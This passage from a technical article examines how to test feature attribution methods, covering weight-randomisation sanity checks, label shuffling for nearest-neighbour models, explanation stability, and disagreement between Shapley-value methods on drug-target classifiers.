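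*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) changes the data instead, so that a model has to use the planted features to be accurate. This doesn't solve the problem for nearest neighbours, because the distance includes every feature, informative or not. Suppose that only feature 1 determines the true label, which is positive when feature 1 is above 0, and that feature 2 is noise. The query is $(1,0)$, and the closest example of each class is $p=(3,0)$ and $n=(-0.5,2)$. With $k=1$, the model correctly predicts the positive class, with a margin of 2.25. Splitting the margin by feature gives feature 1 a score of $2.25-4=-1.75$ and feature 2 a score of $4-0=4$. These scores are correct because feature 2 decided the prediction, but a test that requires feature 1 to rank highest would reject them.

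For these models, the distance is a better source of known answers. If we give a feature a weight of 0 in the distance, it can't affect the prediction, so a method meant to explain the model should give it a score of 0. This test catches some errors, but it doesn't show what the other scores should be, since those depend on the reference.

### Scrambling a neural network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of explanations for image classifiers. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and compares the explanations before and after. The other trains the same network on randomly permuted labels. The network memorised more than 95% of these labels, but its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

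Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps after the network's weights were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using a classifier. Such a method can't reveal faults in what a model has learned, however sensible its maps look. The maps from plain gradients changed substantially, so that method passed the test.

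Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked features similarly before and after the model's weights were randomised, as long as the signs of the attributions were ignored. The outline of a bird also remained visible in the map. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input's values, so the input's shape can still appear in the map when nothing the model learned is left.

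The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result of a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares explanations of an image classifier before and after randomising all its weights. For its own method, the cosine similarity was 0.963, which looks like a failure, but the rank correlation was $-0.163$. The top 10% of image patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity can be high whenever all the scores are of similar size. For example, the lists $(10,11,12)$ and $(12,11,10)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the features in opposite orders.

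A useless method can easily pass a randomisation test by producing random noise, which changes completely every time. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that uncorrelated noise gets nearly the best possible result on the image similarity measure common in these tests. They also show why a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure when the upper layers of a network are randomised. If the lower layers hardly react to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation changed less than gradient methods when the weights were randomised, but did better than gradient methods in a test that blurred parts of the image.

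Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. That seems right for a method whose explanations don't change at all. When two methods' explanations both change, the method with the larger change isn't necessarily better. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on models of the Earth system, adds useful controls. It randomises the weights with five seeds and compares the explanations of both the trained and the randomised models with the raw input, which can reveal a method that mostly copies the input.

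*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) applies a randomisation check to a method that explains the distance between two embeddings by hiding random parts of one image. For a bee compared with a fly, shuffling the last layer's weights produced a map with a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the original. But shuffling one layer at a time, with the others kept intact, gave a correlation as high as 0.92. It would help to know how much the distance itself changed in that case, because if it barely changed, the explanation should have stayed much the same too.

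### Shuffling the labels of stored examples

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained weights to scramble, but we can shuffle the labels of its stored examples. This requires no retraining, because the labels are part of the model. Take a query at $(0,0)$ with $k=1$ and three stored examples, and let B and C exchange labels:

| | Squared distance | Original label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
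| A, $(1,0)$ | 1 | + | + |
| B, $(0,2)$ | 4 | + | − |
| C, $(3,0)$ | 9 | − | + |

The model predicts the positive class before and after the exchange, because A is still the nearest example. The closest negative example changes from C to B, and the scores from splitting the margin change from $(8,0)$ to $(-1,4)$.

A list that only explains why A is close to the query might give the squared difference on each feature, $(1,0)$, or each feature's contribution to a dot product. These numbers don't depend on the labels, so shuffling the labels doesn't change them. The list can still be right about the similarity between the query and A, but it can't explain why the model chose one class over the other.

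A faithful list doesn't have to change in every shuffle. If we flip all three labels, the prediction becomes negative, but the comparison is still between A and C. The scores are again $(8,0)$, because they measure support for whichever class the model predicts. With $k=1$, the model predicts the nearest example's class, so that example stays in the comparison after every shuffle. Only the closest example of the other class can change. With many examples and balanced classes, this is the second-nearest example overall in about half the shuffles. We should therefore expect the scores to change in many shuffles, but not expect their average correlation with the original scores to be zero.

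For a weighted distance, we can also shuffle the feature weights. In the three-feature example, the unweighted scores were $(9,-1,-1)$, and weights of $(4,1,0)$ turn them into $(36,-1,0)$. If we shuffle the weights to $(0,4,1)$, the scores become $(0,-4,-1)$ and the label flips. A method that ignored the weights would still give feature 1 the largest score, although that feature no longer affects the distance. Shuffling labels might not expose this mistake, so both checks are worth running.

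### Small changes to the query

Vascotto and colleagues measured whether similar cases get similar explanations. For each test case $x$, they generated 100 altered copies. Each number moved about 5% of the way towards its value in a typical case nearby, and each category had a 5% chance of switching to that case's category. They discarded the copies that changed the predicted label and averaged the rank correlation between the lists for the rest:

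$$\hat R(x)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde x\in N}\rho\big(e(x),e(\tilde x)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of remaining copies, $e$ is the list of scores and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. They explained k-nearest neighbours by comparing average distances to the two classes, a random forest by the impurity at each split along the query's path, and a neural network by DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference back through the layers. They also tried LIME and SHAP on the neural network. These are the average scores, multiplied by 100:

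| Dataset | k-NN | Random forest | Network: DeepLIFT | Network: LIME | Network: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 | 13.5 |
| Bank | 52.3 | 73.5 | 78.7 | 33.1 | 10.3 |
| HELOC (credit) | 71.0 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 9.3 |
| Cancer | 83.3 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| White wine | 69.6 | 66.6 | 93.0 | 54.0 | 36.1 |
| Average | 67.5 | 78.1 | 87.9 | 36.8 | 17.3 |

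Among the three models' own explanations, the one for k-nearest neighbours was the least stable on average, though the random forest's was less stable on the cancer and wine data. Each model had a different explanation method, so the first three columns don't show whether the model or the method caused the differences in stability. The last three columns all use the same network, so they show that the method can affect stability a great deal.

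Vascotto and colleagues suggest that the k-nearest-neighbour list varies because it always includes examples of the other class, which may be far away. An invented example shows how this can happen. With $k=1$, let the positive example be $(1,1)$ and the negative ones $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$. The second query differs from the first by only 0.1 on each feature:

| Query | Closest negative example | Scores | Margin |
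|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1,0)$ | $(10,0)$ | $(97.2,-1)$ | 96.2 |
| $(0,0.1)$ | $(0,10)$ | $(-1,97.2)$ | 96.2 |

The ranking reverses although the label and the margin stay the same. Both rankings are correct, because the margin compares the positive example with a different negative example for each query. A method that gave both queries the same ranking would be more stable but would be wrong about at least one of the comparisons.

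Averaging over both negative examples gives $(48.2,49)$ for the first query and $(49,48.2)$ for the second. The scores now hardly change, but the ranking still reverses, so the rank correlation is $-1$ as before. A measure based on ranks can't distinguish this small change from the earlier jump, so it would be better to report the change in the scores as well.

The propagation method of Bley and colleagues also reduces such jumps because it spreads the margin over several neighbours. With $k=5$ and the recommended setting, replacing one neighbour changes only a fifth of its class's average.

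For the distance split, we can check whether a jump in a feature's score is justified. If the deciding examples $p$ and $n$ stay the same and feature $i$ changes by $\delta_i$, its score should change by exactly $2(p_i-n_i)\delta_i$. Any other change is an error in the calculation. If the deciding examples change, we should expect a jump.

Some instability comes from random sampling rather than from changes to the query. Meijer and Bos explained the same pair of images repeatedly with different random masks. The standard deviation per pixel was about 0.14 with 100 masks and 0.03 with 2,000. They kept the masks fixed when they tested small changes to the image, so that the result measured only the effect of those changes. Running a sampled method twice on an unchanged query easily shows how much of its instability is sampling noise.

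High stability doesn't show that a list is faithful either. A list that ranked age first and income second for every applicant would get a perfect stability score, even if the model used neither. Vascotto and colleagues also tested whether unstable explanations could be used to flag cases where the three models might disagree about the label. For k-nearest neighbours, they measured how often a case on which the models agreed had a more stable explanation than one on which they disagreed. This happened 45% of the time on the income data, 41% on the bank data and 51% on the wine data, so stability was no better than chance on those three datasets. It happened 84% of the time on the cancer data, but the models disagreed on only 4 of the 50 cases.

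### Ten drug targets

Agreement between two methods that explain the same prediction may not confirm either explanation. Lamens and Bajorath tested how often methods based on Shapley values agree. They chose ten proteins that drugs can act on, each with between 1,305 and 3,858 known active compounds, and added an equal number of randomly chosen compounds that they presumed inactive. Each compound had 2,048 binary features describing the surroundings of its atoms.

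For each protein, they trained four types of model on ten different splits of the data. All four were highly accurate. They explained every model with KernelSHAP and with a method made for that type of model:

- TreeSHAP for a random forest.
- DeepSHAP for a neural network with one hidden layer.
- SVERAD for a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel.
- SVETA for a support vector machine with a Tanimoto kernel.

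For the random forest, KernelSHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with TreeSHAP's. For the other three models, KernelSHAP agreed poorly with the specialised method. But KernelSHAP's scores for the two support vector machines had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, and correlations of 0.76 and 0.74 with its scores for the neural network. Using the same method on two models could therefore produce more similar scores than using two methods on the same model.

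For the support vector machines, KernelSHAP also concentrated its scores on fewer features than SVERAD and SVETA did. Fewer than 20% of the features accounted for 90% of the total magnitude of KernelSHAP's scores, compared with about 60% for SVERAD and SVETA. The way the methods treat missing features probably explains part of the difference. If the query and all the background compounds lack a feature, replacing it changes nothing, so KernelSHAP gives it a score of 0. SVERAD can still give it a nonzero score if one of the support vectors has it.

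Lamens and Bajorath then used remove-and-retrain, which deletes features and trains a new model. They ranked each feature by the sum of its absolute scores over all test compounds and removed the lowest-ranked features first. Removing features at random quickly made the models less accurate. When features were removed in ranked order, accuracy stayed high until about 2,000 of the 2,048 were gone, and the curves were similar for KernelSHAP and the specialised methods. About 50 features were enough for a moderately accurate model.

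They conclude that all the methods found features that determine the predictions. The random control supports this for the highest-ranked features, but the test couldn't distinguish between lists that disagreed strongly, for several reasons:

- Absolute values hide the signs. If one method gave two features scores of 3 and $-1$ for every compound and another gave $-3$ and 1, the test would rank the features identically.
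- Adding up the scores hides differences between compounds. Two methods could agree on which features matter overall and disagree about every single prediction.
- Accuracy hardly changed while the first 2,000 features were removed, so the test says little about their order.
- A retrained model can replace a missing feature with another that carries the same information.

In another test, which did separate the methods, Lamens and Bajorath switched each feature of a compound from present to absent, or the reverse, and compared the change in the prediction with the feature's score. For features that active compounds lacked, the scores from SVERAD and SVETA matched these changes better than KernelSHAP's did. But switching a feature is itself a removal rule. When a compound lacks a feature, switching adds it, whereas KernelSHAP replaces its value with one from the background, which will often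 be "absent" too. The result therefore doesn't prove that KernelSHAP's scores were wrong for the comparison it makes.

### Does disagreement mean that a method is wrong?

Two lists of attributions can disagree even when both are exact. The lists $(9,-1,-1)$ and $(-6,0,4)$, which explain the three-feature example using different references, have a correlation of $-0.92$. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that most disagreement between popular methods arises because they measure effects differently and use different references.

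Agreement between methods can also mislead. In the earlier example with two redundant features, gradients and occlusion each gave both features a score of 0 when explaining the label, although replacing both features flipped it. The methods agreed because each varies one feature while holding the other fixed, so both missed the features' joint effect.

Sarpong and Commey recommend checking three things before treating a disagreement between two attribution methods as a real conflict. Both methods should explain the same output and the same features. They should use the same reference and the same rule for missing features. Each estimate should also be close to what the method would give with much more computation.

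KernelSHAP and SVERAD fail the second check because they treat missing features differently, whereas KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, which agreed closely, treat them alike. Lamens and Bajorath suggest running a general and a specialised method side by side, which is sensible if the two methods also match on these choices. Otherwise, a low correlation could have causes ranging from sampling error to a difference in what the methods measure.
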